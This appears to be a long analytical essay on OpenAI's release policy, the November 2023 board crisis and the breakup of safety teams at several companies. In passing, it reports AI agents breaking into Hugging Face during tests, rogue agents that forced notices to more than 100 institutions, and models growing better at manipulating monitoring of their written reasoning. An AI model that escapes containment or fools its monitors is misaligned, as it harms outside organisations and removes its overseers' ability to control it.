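Leaders who launch a product against staff advice often argue that the company can find the product's flaws only by releasing it, or that a rival will release something similar anyway. An executive who makes either argument can accept everything in a safety warning and still conclude that launching will do less harm than waiting. OpenAI has set out both arguments in enough detail for outsiders to check each premise.

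### What a release is supposed to teach

OpenAI releases systems in stages and corrects the problems that use reveals, a policy it calls iterative deployment. Its argument for the policy begins with the limits of testing. In *Our approach to AI safety* (April 2023), the company wrote that it could not predict all the good uses of its technology, "nor all the ways people will abuse it." That is hard to dispute, since millions of users will try things that a few dozen testers never thought of.

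The argument for iterative deployment is much weaker when staff have already described a system's faults than when the remaining faults are unknown, because the company doesn't need the public to find problems it already knows about. Executives can reply that testers may find a fault without knowing how often it will matter, and that they can learn this only from real use. That is sometimes true, but a trial with a few thousand users would often be enough to find out.

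The policy also depends on early faults being small and easy to undo. In *Planning for AGI and beyond* (February 2023), Sam Altman wrote that "a gradual transition to a world with AGI is better than a sudden one." (AGI, artificial general intelligence, is AI that matches people at nearly all mental work.) In *How we think about safety and alignment* (March 2025), OpenAI wrote that it had once expected AGI to arrive in a sudden leap, but now saw it as one point in a series of increasingly useful systems, so that a company could make each system safe by learning from the one before. OpenAI wrote that expecting a leap leads to treating today's systems with "a level of caution disproportionate to their apparent power." Its example was its own decision in 2019 to withhold the language model GPT-2 at first, for fear of misuse.

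Fortune (2025) reported that Miles Brundage, OpenAI's former head of policy research, accused the company of rewriting its history. Brundage had worked on the release of GPT-2, which OpenAI made available in four steps over nine months, and he considered this iterative deployment already. Mowshowitz, in *On OpenAI's Safety and Alignment Philosophy*, warned against concluding that withholding the model merely made OpenAI look silly without first working out exactly why it was a mistake. A model can turn out to be harmless even if withholding it was reasonable given what the company knew at the time.

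Steady growth in ability doesn't guarantee steady growth in harm. A model that is only slightly better at hacking may be the first that can get through a particular defense. OpenAI partly allowed for this in 2025 when it said it would probably test its riskiest future models in secure, controlled settings. The next year, its agents broke into Hugging Face during such a test, and one of the models involved had not yet been released.

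A company must also learn its lessons in time to use them. Altman's 2023 essay called for "a tight feedback loop of rapid learning and careful iteration," but it is difficult to be both rapid and careful when a company releases new models every few months. OpenAI promised more testing time after GPT-4o, but testers later reported having less, and the company is counting on automated tests and monitoring to make up for it. It can correct only the faults it detects, and its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, has since given a reason to doubt the monitoring. According to The AI Downside's *OpenAI's Chief Scientist Calls Its AI ‘An Alien Mind’* (2026), he wrote in a September 2026 essay that the reliability of monitoring a model's written reasoning was "progressively diminishing," partly because models are getting better at manipulating it.

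Even if every premise holds, the argument shows only that a series of small releases is safer than one big release after a long gap. Few of the objectors in these disputes wanted a long gap. They asked for a few more weeks of testing, a filter or a parental control, all of which are compatible with staged releases. Brundage mainly objected to where OpenAI had put the burden of proof. He argued that the 2025 statement favors release unless someone has incontrovertible evidence of immediate danger. Staff can almost never meet that standard before a launch, especially if the launch is supposed to produce the evidence.

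In his 2023 essay, Altman wrote that if the downsides of releasing systems came to outweigh the upsides, OpenAI "would significantly change our plans around continuous deployment." The essay did not explain how anyone would recognize when that had happened.

### David Robinson's resignation

On October 3, 2026, The Atlantic published David Robinson's essay "I Quit OpenAI Because Its Culture Is Broken," in which he wrote that "the time for trial and error is over." He had spent three and a half years at the company, helped draft its Preparedness Framework and overseen the safety reports for 12 launches of frontier models, according to Reuters' *OpenAI safety employee quits, says ‘time for trial and error is over’* (2026).

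Robinson is not a programmer or data scientist. According to Talking Points Memo's *Oh Hey, More AI Stuff*, his team explained OpenAI's models and their risks to the public, and he was skeptical about catastrophic risk when he joined in 2023. He is therefore a better witness to how OpenAI prepares a launch than to what future models will be able to do. His initial skepticism also makes it harder to dismiss him as someone who arrived expecting disaster.

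He accepts that trial and error served OpenAI well when it was building ChatGPT. But he objects that the method guarantees periodic failures, and that these grow as the systems become more powerful. *OpenAI「12朝元老」辞职死谏*, an account of the essay from the Chinese financial site Wallstreetcn (华尔街见闻), gives the argument in the most detail. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Employee Quits With Call for Nuclear-Level Safeguards* (2026) reports it similarly.

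OpenAI could accept that failures are inevitable and still believe that its models are getting safer. The disagreement is about whether serious failures are becoming less likely quickly enough to offset the growing damage each one does. Suppose that the company learns enough from experience to make each generation of models half as likely as the last to fail seriously, but that a failure does three times as much damage. Expected harm then rises by 50% per generation (0.5 × 3 = 1.5). If the damage grows by only half each time, expected harm falls by 25% (0.5 × 1.5 = 0.75). These numbers are invented, and nobody seems to have measured the real ones well enough to settle the disagreement.

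The calculation also assumes that there will always be another generation of models in which to apply the lessons of a failure. That would not be true after a catastrophic, irreversible loss of control. Robinson quoted Paul Christiano, a pioneer of training AI from human feedback who had joined the board of OpenAI's foundation in September. Christiano had warned of a real risk of such a loss of control in the very near future.

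Robinson's best evidence concerns response time. After the Hugging Face breach, OpenAI strengthened its defenses, but they soon failed again. According to Wallstreetcn, monitoring software raised an alarm but did not shut the model down, and two and a half hours passed before a person stopped the training run. If OpenAI's August target of pausing within 30 minutes of such an alert already applied, staff missed it by two hours. The News International's *OpenAI safety leader who led 12 launch reports quits* (2026) reports that Robinson asks readers to imagine agents that behave like ransomware gangs, never sleeping and locking up hospitals' computers. A delay of two and a half hours is much less reassuring for such agents than for a chatbot that flatters people, where it would be an excellent response time.

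He wants AI companies to run like nuclear plants or busy airports, with layers of backup and slow planning, so that one person's mistake can't cause a disaster. *OpenAI safety staffer quits, urges nuclear-style safeguards* (Constantin, 2026) quotes him as writing, "AI companies don't know how – but other people do." To his knowledge, he had never met an OpenAI colleague with practical experience of keeping aircraft in the air or reactors from melting down. The comparison supports his case less clearly than he suggests, because both industries learned a great deal from their accidents. But regulators had to approve a reactor or an airliner before it went into service, and an air crash does not spread to other aircraft.

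OpenAI replied that it makes sure its models don't become more capable than it can safely manage. A spokesperson told Reuters, "we pause training or hold back models when we need to slow down." The company also said it was tightening security in its research systems and working more with outside testers. That week it had canceled GPT-6.1 Astra before release, which is good evidence that it does not rely on trial and error alone. The other pauses of 2026 fit Robinson's description better, since OpenAI slowed down after its agents had already got into other organizations' systems, and it had to notify more than 100 institutions about rogue agents. The reply also leaves OpenAI to decide when to slow down, and Robinson had complained that people who are always sprinting judge this badly.

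### Rivals who will not wait

The argument from competition dates back to OpenAI's beginnings. In a May 2015 email to Elon Musk, which later became evidence in Musk's lawsuit, Altman wrote that it was almost certainly impossible to stop humanity from developing AI. "If it's going to happen anyway," he continued, it would be good for someone other than Google to do it first. Google's executives made a similar argument when they dropped the company's pledge on weapons in 2025.

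Rivals will almost certainly release something eventually, but an executive who cites them to refuse a six-week delay needs the narrower claim that a rival will release something comparable within those six weeks. Rivals also react to one another. Anthropic saw no need to slow down in August 2026, but by early October Dario Amodei had called for the whole industry to do so, with Altman's backing, and in November the company delayed a training run. This doesn't prove that one company's restraint caused another's, but it makes the claim that rivals will go ahead anyway look too strong. Still, restraint by a few companies doesn't bind the rest. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, called the race toward AGI a "very risky gamble" in posts that Fortune (2025) reported. He argued that even a lab that wants to be responsible faces others who can cut corners to catch up.

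Executives also argue that a company that falls behind loses its influence over safety. OpenAI's 2018 charter says the company "must be on the cutting edge of AI capabilities" to affect how AGI changes society. The argument has some merit, because researchers need access to the most capable models to study their faults, and governments listen to the companies that build them. But influence reduces harm only if a company at some point uses it to make something safer, even to its own disadvantage. OpenAI led the market in 2023 and 2024 while its superalignment team was short of computing power. Yet the charter also says that if a safety-conscious project came close to building AGI first, OpenAI would stop competing and help it, to avoid a race that left no time for precautions.

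### The rival clause

In April 2025, OpenAI added a provision about competitors to its safety rules, the Preparedness Framework. If another developer releases a system with dangerous capabilities and without comparable safeguards, OpenAI may lower the safeguards it requires of itself. It must first confirm that such a release has happened. It must also judge that the change would not meaningfully add to the overall risk of severe harm, acknowledge the change publicly, and keep its safeguards stronger than the other developer's.

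The reasoning is based on marginal risk, the danger that one more release adds to what already exists. If anyone can already get help with a biological weapon from a competitor's model, a strict filter on OpenAI's model protects fewer people than it did before. The weakness is that this reasoning lets other companies lower their safeguards toward those of the least careful one. Anthropic's policy of October 2024 contained a similar provision, so a single reckless release could loosen the rules at both companies. OpenAI's safeguards must remain "more protective" than the rival's, but they could still be weak if the rival has very few.

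Still, the clause is a better way to overrule staff than an executive saying in a meeting that Google is about to launch. It requires evidence about the rival, and the public acknowledgment would let outsiders see that OpenAI had used it. It covers only severe harms, so it couldn't be used to justify launching, for example, a companion chatbot that child safety staff have called indefensible. OpenAI's rewrite of the framework, announced in August 2026, could change or drop the clause.

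### A model of the race

*Racing to the Precipice* (2013), by the AI risk researchers Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman, models how competition reduces caution. In the model, several teams try to build the first very powerful AI. Each has a certain ability and chooses how much care to take, from 0 to 1. Care slows a team down, so its score is its ability minus its care, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's AI is certain to cause a disaster if the team took no care and certain not to if it took full care.

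Every team in the model would most like to win safely, but how much it minds losing depends on a parameter called enmity. This ranges from 0, where a team is just as happy if a rival wins safely, to 1, where it regards a rival's safe victory as no better than a disaster.

When two teams know each other's ability, the leader can take at most a level of care equal to its lead divided by the enmity. If it takes more, the other team gains by cutting its own care and overtaking. With a lead of 0.2 and enmity of 0.2 or less, the leader can be fully careful. At an enmity of 0.4, it can take only half of full care, and the chance of disaster is 50%. At an enmity of 1, the chance is 80%. Adding more teams can also increase the danger. Surprisingly, better information about who is ahead can too, because a team that knows a rival is close behind knows exactly how much care would let that rival overtake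 it.

This supports executives who say that the pressure is real and that good intentions don't remove it, but it gives less support to their conclusion. If the leader in the worst case above, with a lead of 0.2 and enmity of 1, took full care and let itself be overtaken, the follower could win while still taking almost 0.8 of full care. The chance of disaster would then be about 20% instead of 80%. The leader refuses to do this because it is unwilling to lose, not for the sake of safety. The model also has a single finish line, whereas a company that launches a chatbot a month late can usually win back at least some of its customers.

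### When a delay reduces harm

A small invented example shows what the argument from competition has to establish. Suppose that launching a product now would cause 100 units of harm and that launching it after a fix would cause 40. The delay sends a share s of its users to a rival, whose product would cause R units of harm if all of them used it. Harm under delay is then

40(1 − s) + Rs.

Delay is better whenever the harm under delay is below 100. For R above 40, this means whenever s is below 60 ÷ (R − 40). The table gives the harm under delay for three rivals.

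| Rival's product (R) | 10% of users leave | 30% leave | 60% leave | Delay is better if s is below |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 46 | 58 | 76 | 1 |
| 150 | 51 | 73 | 106 | 0.55 |
| 400 | 76 | 148 | 256 | 0.17 |

If the rival's product is as dangerous as the company's own unfixed one, delay reduces harm unless every user leaves. Losing 60% of users would be a severe commercial loss, but harm would still fall from 100 to 76. The argument against delay therefore needs more than the premise that rivals will release anyway. It also requires the rival's product to be more dangerous than the one the company's own staff are warning about. At R = 150, delay does more harm only if over half the users leave, and at R = 400 it does more harm if more than a sixth leave.

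Executives rarely claim in public that their product is safer than its rivals, perhaps because it is awkward to say this about a product with a known fault. Some Google employees did believe that Bard was safer than competing chatbots, and if they were right, the company had a better case for launching it than its haste suggested. A company can usually test such a claim by trying its rivals' products.

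The model leaves out the harm from losing influence, which can be called L. If R is 100 and 30% of users leave, delay causes 58 units of harm before counting L, so launching is justified only if L exceeds 42. That is more than the harm the rival's product does to the users who left, and it seems a lot for a delay of a few weeks. The fix might also fail. If it has only an even chance of working, expected harm after the delay is 70 for those who stay, and if R is 150, the delay is worthwhile only if fewer than 38% of users leave.

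A more serious omission is that some harms don't grow with the number of users. Someone who wants to build a weapon needs only one model that will help, and an agent can escape during training, before it has any users. If a rival carelessly releases a model that helps build weapons, a company's own delay can become nearly pointless, which is the situation the rival clause was written for. But competition doesn't excuse risking an escape, because a rival's recklessness doesn't make the company's own agent less likely to escape.

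The example also leaves out the value of what a company learns from launching. An executive could include it, but it would be smallest in the situations where people cite competition most. Iterative deployment requires enough time between releases to apply the lessons of the last one, and a company that says it can't spare six weeks to fix a fault its staff have already found will struggle to find time to fix faults its customers find later.

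## OpenAI's board crisis of November 2023

In 2023 Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's chief scientist, and Mira Murati, its chief technology officer, took complaints about Sam Altman to the board of directors, the only body that could overrule him. Both considered Altman dishonest with his executives. The board dismissed him, then took him back within five days. It is harder to say whether Sutskever and Murati were also objecting about safety, because the people involved described their reasons differently.

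### What Sutskever and Murati gave the directors

Murati first complained to Altman himself. *Mira Murati's deposition pulled back the curtain on Sam Altman's ouster* (Field, 2026) describes a September 2022 document, which she apparently shared with him, in which she wrote that "constant panic" about projects and people was causing chaos. She also wrote that Altman wanted $100 million in revenue and did not mind how the company got it.

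Sutskever had considered removing Altman for at least a year but thought it was not feasible while most directors were friendly with Altman. That changed after several directors left in quick succession. The *Ilya Sutskever Deposition Transcript*, from sworn testimony he gave in October 2025 for Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI, records that he then took his concerns to the three independent directors: Helen Toner, an AI policy researcher, and the technology executives Tasha McCauley and Adam D'Angelo. They asked him for supporting screenshots.

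Sutskever thought the directors should dismiss Altman and sent them a 52-page memo, which began by accusing Altman of a "consistent pattern of lying" and of setting executives against one another. He sent it in a disappearing email because he feared leaks, and kept it from Altman, who he thought would make the discussions with the directors "disappear." A separate memo criticized Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president.

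Most or all of the screenshots came from Murati. Sutskever had not checked her accounts with the other people they concerned, and when a lawyer asked why, he answered, "It didn't occur to me." He had suggested that the directors speak to some of these people but did not know whether they had. He testified that he had since learned "the critical importance of firsthand knowledge." The memo and Murati's own complaints should therefore count largely as one source. The directors did have other evidence, since they had spoken to Murati and dealt with Altman themselves.

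### The dismissal and the return

On November 16, Sutskever and the three independent directors signed a document dismissing Altman and making Murati interim chief executive. They announced the decision the next day, saying only that Altman had not been "consistently candid" with them. They also removed Brockman from the board, and he resigned from the company within hours.

OpenAI's executives told the directors that the company would be destroyed unless Altman returned, and that its destruction would be contrary to its mission. Sutskever recalled Toner replying that destroying the company could be consistent with the mission. Sutskever thought this might be true in some extreme case but definitely wasn't true then.

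That weekend the directors also discussed a merger in which Anthropic would take over OpenAI's leadership. Seven former OpenAI leaders, including Dario Amodei, had founded Anthropic. According to Sutskever's memo, Amodei had wanted to run all of OpenAI's research and have Brockman fired. Sutskever opposed the merger, and the talks soon ended because of practical obstacles.

On Sunday night the directors replaced Murati with Emmett Shear, an outsider. By then she was trying to bring Altman back, and she and Altman exchanged 78 text messages in 14 hours. More than 750 employees signed a letter threatening to leave for Microsoft, which had offered to hire them all to work under Altman. Murati signed first, and Sutskever, who also signed, later testified that he was trying to save the company (Ortutay and O'Brien, 2026, *Sam Altman defends himself as a ‘honest and trustworthy businessperson’*).

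On November 21 the board agreed to rehire Altman. Sutskever, Toner and McCauley left the board. D'Angelo stayed, and Bret Taylor and Larry Summers joined him.

### How much of the dispute was about safety

The strongest safety complaint concerned GPT-4 Turbo and the Deployment Safety Board, OpenAI's joint review body with Microsoft. Murati testified that Altman told her OpenAI's legal department had decided the model did not need the board's review. Peters (2026), in *Mira Murati tells the court that she couldn’t trust Sam Altman’s words*, reports that Murati checked with Jason Kwon, who had joined OpenAI as its general counsel, and that his account did not match Altman's. When a lawyer asked whether Altman had told her the truth, Murati said no.

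The complaint is about safety as well as honesty, because a false answer could have let a model skip its review. Murati made sure the model went through the Deployment Safety Board anyway. At the 2026 trial, Musk's lawyer contended that Altman had released GPT-4 Turbo without a safety review (The Mendocino Voice, 2026). Murati's sworn account contradicts this and is better evidence, since she handled the matter herself. She also used the milder word "misalignment" for the difference between Altman's and Kwon's statements, so Altman may have misunderstood Kwon or misremembered a conversation. Sutskever never asked Kwon about it.

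Wall Street Journal reporter Keach Hagey describes an earlier and potentially more serious case. In the winter of 2022, Altman reportedly told OpenAI's directors that the Deployment Safety Board had approved three contentious additions to GPT-4. Toner asked for proof and found that it had approved only one. If this is accurate, Altman misinformed the directors overseeing him about a safety check they were relying on. Toner has said more generally that Altman gave the directors inaccurate information about formal safety processes, according to South China Morning Post's *Former OpenAI director details ousting of CEO Sam Altman*. Her statement fits Hagey's account but may not be independent of it, since Toner could have been one of Hagey's sources.

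TechCrunch's *Elon Musk’s lawsuit is putting OpenAI’s safety record under the microscope* lists Microsoft's GPT-4 test in India as one of the red flags that led to Altman's dismissal. It is not publicly known when Altman learned of the test, so it is unclear whether he kept it from the directors.

The ChatGPT launch is a weaker example. Toner said the directors learned of it from Twitter. Shivon Zilis, another director at the time, testified that the board "voiced extreme concern" about a release "without any semblance of board communication," according to Khaleej Times' *In OpenAI trial, former technology chief says Altman sowed 'chaos'* (2026). Zilis works for Musk's company Neuralink and has four children with him, so she was not a neutral witness, but her account agrees with Toner's. Taylor and Summers have replied that ChatGPT was a research project built on a model that had been available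 for more than eight months. That is a good reason to think the launch was not especially dangerous, but it does not explain why nobody told the directors.

Murati called her criticism "completely management related." Toner testified that there was "no one single cause" and described a pattern of behavior involving Altman's honesty and resistance to oversight. McCauley said the directors had "real doubts that we could trust what the CEO was telling us," at a time when she expected the stakes for AI safety to rise. Sutskever said at the trial that Altman's conduct was "not conducive to any grand goal," including the creation of safe AGI, according to a Reuters report carried by the radio station 97.9 WEVE.

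The crisis was therefore mainly a dispute about honesty, which mattered to safety in at least two reported cases. That connection seems to have been important to Toner and McCauley, but Murati, who had the best evidence about GPT-4 Turbo, seems to have cared more about whether she could do her job.

There was also a struggle for power. Sutskever accused Altman of telling him and Jakub Pachocki, another senior researcher, conflicting things about how the company would be run, so Sutskever's own authority was partly at issue. Toner's board seat was in danger too. In October 2023 she had published a paper that praised Anthropic and criticized OpenAI. Sutskever thought publishing it was close to "obviously inappropriate" for a director and for a time supported removing her. Toner says Altman lied to other directors to push her out. If he did, she had both a personal grievance and firsthand evidence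 for the complaint she was judging.

### Altman's answer and the WilmerHale review

At the trial, Altman rejected the testimony that he was dishonest, saying, "I believe I am an honest and trustworthy businessperson." KTVU's *Live updates* (2026) reports that the jury sided with him against Musk. But Musk's case was about whether OpenAI's leaders had betrayed its charitable purpose, so the verdict doesn't settle what Altman told Murati or the directors in 2022 and 2023.

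The new board commissioned a review from the law firm WilmerHale. The firm examined more than 30,000 documents and conducted dozens of interviews, and OpenAI published a summary in March 2024. WilmerHale concluded that the old board had acted within its broad discretion but that Altman's conduct "did not mandate removal." It found that the directors had acted quickly, without a full inquiry and without giving Altman a chance to answer their concerns. Sutskever later agreed that the process was rushed and blamed the directors' inexperience.

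WilmerHale found that Altman's dismissal "did not arise out of concerns regarding product safety or security" and attributed it to a loss of trust between him and the board. This was the finding most helpful to Altman, and Taylor and Summers have cited it against Toner and McCauley's account. It rules out the popular early theory that a dangerous new model had alarmed the directors. But the loss of trust could still have come partly from what Altman said about safety reviews, because directors can doubt a chief executive's reports without believing that a particular product is unsafe.

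WilmerHale also concluded that the directors' public statement had "accurately recounted" their decision and reasons. This supports the view that they really did fire Altman because they thought he lacked candor, but it doesn't establish that they were right about him.

OpenAI did not publish the full findings or the evidence behind them. The summary does not mention GPT-4 Turbo, the India test or the Deployment Safety Board, or give a conclusion on whether Altman had lied to anyone. It also does not explain what conduct would have "mandated" removal, a high bar given that a board may dismiss a chief executive for much less. Taylor and Summers, who oversaw the review, had joined the board as part of the deal that brought Altman back. Sutskever testified that he knew of no reason to doubt their independence, but outsiders would have less need to rely on that independence if OpenAI had released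 the full findings.

### Why most staff sided with Altman

The directors asked employees to accept the loss of a successful chief executive without explaining what he had done. WilmerHale found that the directors had not expected the dismissal to destabilize the company (Gerut, 2024, *Sam Altman confirms return to OpenAI board*). Sutskever had expected employees not to "feel strongly either way." Meanwhile, Altman and Brockman were reportedly phoning staff and calling the dismissal "an evil coup," according to McCauley's testimony.

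Murati could have told employees that some of the complaints came from her. Toner testified that she "seemed totally uninterested" in doing so, although her conversations with the directors had been a significant factor in their decision. Murati wanted the directors to justify the dismissal to her, but they were counting on her to make it credible to everyone else. As Toner put it, "she didn't realize that she was the wind." Murati explained that she had wanted Altman to stay as chief executive and feared the company would fall apart. Her earlier complaints are consistent with this, since she could have wanted him to behave better without wanting him fired.

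Employees also had a lot of money at stake. OpenAI was preparing a sale of employees' shares that would have valued the company at $90 billion. Hagey told TWiT, a technology podcast network, that employees were "looking at millions of dollars each" and thought their shares would be worthless if Altman left. Microsoft's job offer made the threat to resign much less risky. Many of the 750 people who signed the letter presumably also admired Altman or thought the directors had behaved recklessly, and Sutskever signed while still believing what he had written in his memo. But the letter is poor evidence that the complaints were false, because most of the people who signed it had never seen them.

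### Who lost and gained influence

The board fully accommodated Sutskever by dismissing Altman, then reversed itself. Toner and McCauley lost the authority they had used to act on Sutskever's complaint, which makes their departure a removal. The word "retaliation" fits less well, because the directors agreed to the settlement and most of the staff had demanded that they leave.

Sutskever lost his board seat. Most of Kahn's sources believed he also lost the influence that had helped his team get computing power. He resigned the following May and later testified that he had left because he had "a big new vision" better suited to a new company. Murati, who had publicly changed sides, remained chief technology officer until she left in 2024.

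Altman ended the crisis in a stronger position. He rejoined the board in March 2024, when it expressed full confidence in him and added three directors whose experience was mainly in running large organizations. Rosie Campbell, then on OpenAI's AGI Readiness team, testified that she had worried after the crisis because the directors who replaced those leaving lacked "the same kind of safety experience." Zico Kolter's later appointment to lead the Safety and Security Committee partly addressed that concern.

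In March 2024 the board also set up an anonymous whistleblower hotline for employees and contractors. This was an improvement on disappearing emails, and it might have helped someone in Murati's position report a dispute over a safety review without confronting Altman. It was less promising for complaints about Altman himself, since employees had just seen three of the four directors who acted on such complaints leave the board.

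## Dissolving and reorganizing safety and ethics teams

Employees on a safety or ethics team can raise objections as part of their job, alongside colleagues who share their concerns. Since 2022, Microsoft, Meta and OpenAI have each broken up at least one such team. They usually said the work would continue elsewhere in the company, and in some cases it did.

News reports tend to use "disbanding" for three quite different changes. In a dissolution, the company closes the team and gives its work to nobody. In a dispersal, it closes the team but moves the members and their tasks into product or research groups. In a change of reporting line, the team stays together but reports to a different executive. Companies often combine these, as Microsoft did when it dispersed most of one team and laid off the rest five months later.

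### Two tests

A capacity test asks whether the company does less safety work after the change. It compares five things before and after:

- headcount, meaning people who still spend most of their time on safety
- budget, including computing power
- authority to block a launch
- access to senior leaders
- the research agenda, meaning whether anyone continues the team's projects

When a company reorganizes a safety or ethics team, a change in the research agenda is the easiest to overlook, because researchers can keep their jobs while working on something else. Outsiders often learn the team's headcount but almost never its budget, so their accounts of a reorganization are usually incomplete.

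A dissent test is whether leaders made the change because the team had objected to something. A closure just after a warning is more suspicious than one just after the team's head resigned. The evidence also includes whether the reasons leaders gave in public match what they told staff. If the company simultaneously closed groups that had never objected to anything, cost or strategy is a likelier explanation. If it closed only safety teams, its leaders may have placed little value on the work, which is different from punishing someone for a warning.

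| Team and closure | Size | Reason or occasion | Where members went | What took over |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft ethics and society, March 2023 | About 30 in 2020, about 7 at the end | Pressure to release OpenAI's models quickly, then company-wide layoffs | Most moved within Microsoft in 2022; the rest lost their jobs | Office of Responsible AI and staff in product teams |
| Meta Responsible AI, November 2023 | Unknown, after layoffs earlier that year | More focus on generative AI | Mostly the generative AI product group, some to AI infrastructure | No single team |
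| OpenAI superalignment, May 2024 | About 25 | Both leaders resigned | Other research groups | No single team |
| OpenAI AGI Readiness, October 2024 | Unknown | Its leader resigned | Could apply for other OpenAI jobs | No single team |
| OpenAI Mission Alignment, February 2026 | 7 | Its leader took a new post | Other OpenAI teams | The post of chief futurist, until July 2026 |

### Microsoft's ethics and society team

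The best evidence of any leader's reasons is a recording of a late 2022 meeting, which Platformer's *Microsoft just laid off one of its responsible AI teams* describes. John Montgomery, a corporate vice president for AI, told the ethics and society team that the chief executive and the chief technology officer were applying "very very high" pressure to get OpenAI's models to customers fast. For that reason, he said, much of the team would move to other parts of Microsoft. An employee asked him to reconsider, citing the harm the company had done to society. "Can I reconsider? I don't think I will," Montgomery answered. He added that the team was not going away but "evolving," with more of its work done inside product teams. On March 6, 2023, he told the roughly seven remaining members that Microsoft was eliminating the team.

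The team's engineers, designers and philosophers had turned Microsoft's general AI principles into rules for particular products. In a 2022 memo, they warned that Bing Image Creator could copy living artists' styles almost perfectly from a prompt giving only the artist's name and a medium. They suggested blocking the names of living artists and setting up a marketplace for the artists' own work. Employees told Platformer that Microsoft did neither, but Microsoft says it changed the tool before launch to address the memo.

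Microsoft kept the Office of Responsible AI, which writes the company's rules, and said its overall investment in responsible AI was growing. That may have been true, but a larger rule-writing office does not replace the people who helped designers apply the rules. One former employee recalled product staff reading the principles and saying, "I don't know how this applies." Shane Jones ran into a similar problem within about a year. By his account, the office did not pass reports on to the product team, though the old team might not have handled them any better. Microsoft still reduced the number of people working on safety and weakened the link between its principles and its products.

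It is harder to say whether Microsoft did so because of dissent. It cut the team to seven people in October 2022, the month it launched Image Creator in its first countries, so the timing looks bad. The final cut came during layoffs of 10,000 people, but those layoffs don't explain why Microsoft eliminated every job in this team. Montgomery gave speed as the reason and did not mention the memo. Fortune (2023) thought it easy to see the closure as the removal of "bothersome friction." The recording supports that reading, but there is no good evidence that Microsoft closed the team in retaliation for the memo.

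### Meta's two teams

Meta shut its Responsible Innovation team in September 2022, before it broke up its Responsible AI team. Responsible Innovation had about two dozen engineers and ethics experts who looked for possible harms in new products. According to Fortune (2022), Meta said it would find new roles for most of them but could not guarantee one for everyone.

Meta laid off some members of its Responsible AI team in 2023 and split up the rest that November, according to TechTarget's *Possible reasons for Meta disbanding its responsible AI team*. Most of those who remained went to the group building generative AI products. Meta spokesperson Jon Carvill said they would keep supporting responsible AI work across the company, according to IBTimes UK's *Meta Splits Up Its Responsible AI Team*. The effect of the November move depends on what the former members did in their new jobs, which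 Carvill's statement does not specify.

No public evidence links the closure to an objection by the team. Meta had been moving AI staff closer to its products since at least 2022. *Meta Decentralizes AI Effort* describes this shift and gives Microsoft as an earlier example. Strategy is therefore the likelier explanation, but closing two ethics teams in 14 months suggests that Meta's leaders didn't much value having a separate one.

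### Why the order of events matters at OpenAI

OpenAI closed the superalignment team after its leaders, Jan Leike and Ilya Sutskever, had left. Leike posted "I resigned" on May 15, 2024, and news of the closure came two days later, along with his explanation. Popular Science's *OpenAI dissolved its team dedicated to preventing rogue AI* reports that other research groups absorbed the remaining members. This order of events weakens the claim that OpenAI dissolved the team to punish Leike and Sutskever. But Leike had quit partly because the team was short of computing power, so company leaders could have brought about its end by withholding resources, without deciding to close it.

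The resignations also don't explain why OpenAI did not appoint a new leader. When Johannes Heidecke, its head of safety systems, announced plans to leave in July 2026, the company named Saachi Jain as interim head and began looking for a permanent one. It could have done the same in 2024 for the 25-person team, which was ten months into a four-year project.

Peter Salib, a law professor at the University of Houston, argued in *OpenAI No Longer Takes Safety Seriously* (2024) that the company had abandoned its commitment to safety research. He reasoned that OpenAI was the best place in the world for people worried about AI risk to work, so they would leave only if that had happened. He considered whether the work had become obsolete and its two leaders were clinging to their positions, but rejected this because both could easily have moved to well-paid work on making AI more capable. Even if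 OpenAI's managers had honestly changed their minds about the danger, he thought ten months was far too soon to drop the precaution.

His point about obsolescence is convincing, but he concludes too quickly from it that the company had stopped caring. OpenAI's leaders could still have worried about catastrophe and preferred to test the models they had rather than study models that did not exist, which is roughly what Sam Altman and Greg Brockman wrote that week. On that view, the company gave up one research agenda and kept another. That is still a real loss if the abandoned work was more important, as Leike believed.

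For the AGI Readiness team, it is less clear whether the leader's resignation or the decision to close the team came first. Fortune (2024) reported that Miles Brundage, who led the team, announced on October 23, 2024 that he was leaving to work with fewer constraints. Obsolete's *End of an Era* reported the resignation and the closure together, and added that Brundage did not think OpenAI was ready for AGI. He may have left knowing that the team would close, or OpenAI may have closed it because he was leaving. There is no evidence in either case that the company was punishing him. The team's research agenda did suffer. According to Piedmont Exedra, Rosie Campbell testified that members could look for other jobs at OpenAI, but that she also left because she saw none that would let her focus on the same work.

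OpenAI dissolved its Mission Alignment team in early 2026 while the team's leader, Joshua Achiam, was still at the company. Platformer's *OpenAI disbanded its mission alignment team* reports that all seven employees moved to other teams and that Achiam became "chief futurist." Some accounts call the team the successor to superalignment, which would mean OpenAI had closed its main long-term safety team twice in two years.

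That description is probably wrong. TechCrunch's story on the closure, as quoted by the website Ftrain, describes a team that explained OpenAI's mission to the public and to employees. Platformer likewise describes the team's job as promoting the mission. The confusion may come from a similar name. *OpenAI disbands mission alignment team* quotes a job posting for an Alignment team that researches how to make AI follow human intent. OpenAI still had a head of alignment, Mia Glaese, that July, according to Gizmodo. OpenAI therefore lost a group that could remind colleagues of the company's purpose, but probably little technical research. Achiam's new post might have preserved some access to leaders, but Achiam resigned about five months later.

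### The reorganization of summer 2026

In July 2026, Mark Chen, OpenAI's chief research officer, put the safety teams under Glaese, who became vice president of research and safety. Chen wrote in a memo, quoted in TNW's *OpenAI has folded safety into research again*, that safety work needed "an earlier and more direct role" in decisions about models and launches.

The Financial Times then reported that OpenAI had also disbanded its preparedness team, but OpenAI denies this. Both sides agree that separate leaders now handle biological and cyber risks, and OpenAI says that they and the leader for AI self-improvement all report to Jain. They mainly disagree about whether people who report to the same boss but work in different groups are still a team. The team's former head, Dylan Scandinaro, stayed to work on AI that improves itself, which TNW's *OpenAI split up the team that assessed catastrophic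 model risks* (2026) calls a narrower job. No one appears to have been laid off, so headcount probably fell less than it had at Microsoft.

Besides Heidecke and Achiam, the senior safety staff who left that summer included Sandhini Agarwal, who had led safety teams, and Chloé Bakalar, the head of ethics. Bakalar was reportedly the company's only dedicated ethicist (Tom's Guide, *OpenAI's head of ethics just quit*). But OpenAI was also replacing executives outside safety before going public. Axios' *OpenAI sheds senior execs in pre-IPO refresh* (2026) reports that the chief revenue officer and the former chief operating officer announced their exits in the same week in August, and that an unnamed source called the departures an overdue clearing out of underperforming leaders. This makes it less likely that OpenAI singled out safety staff for their views, though it still lost a lot of safety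 experience within a few weeks.

### The argument over separate and embedded teams

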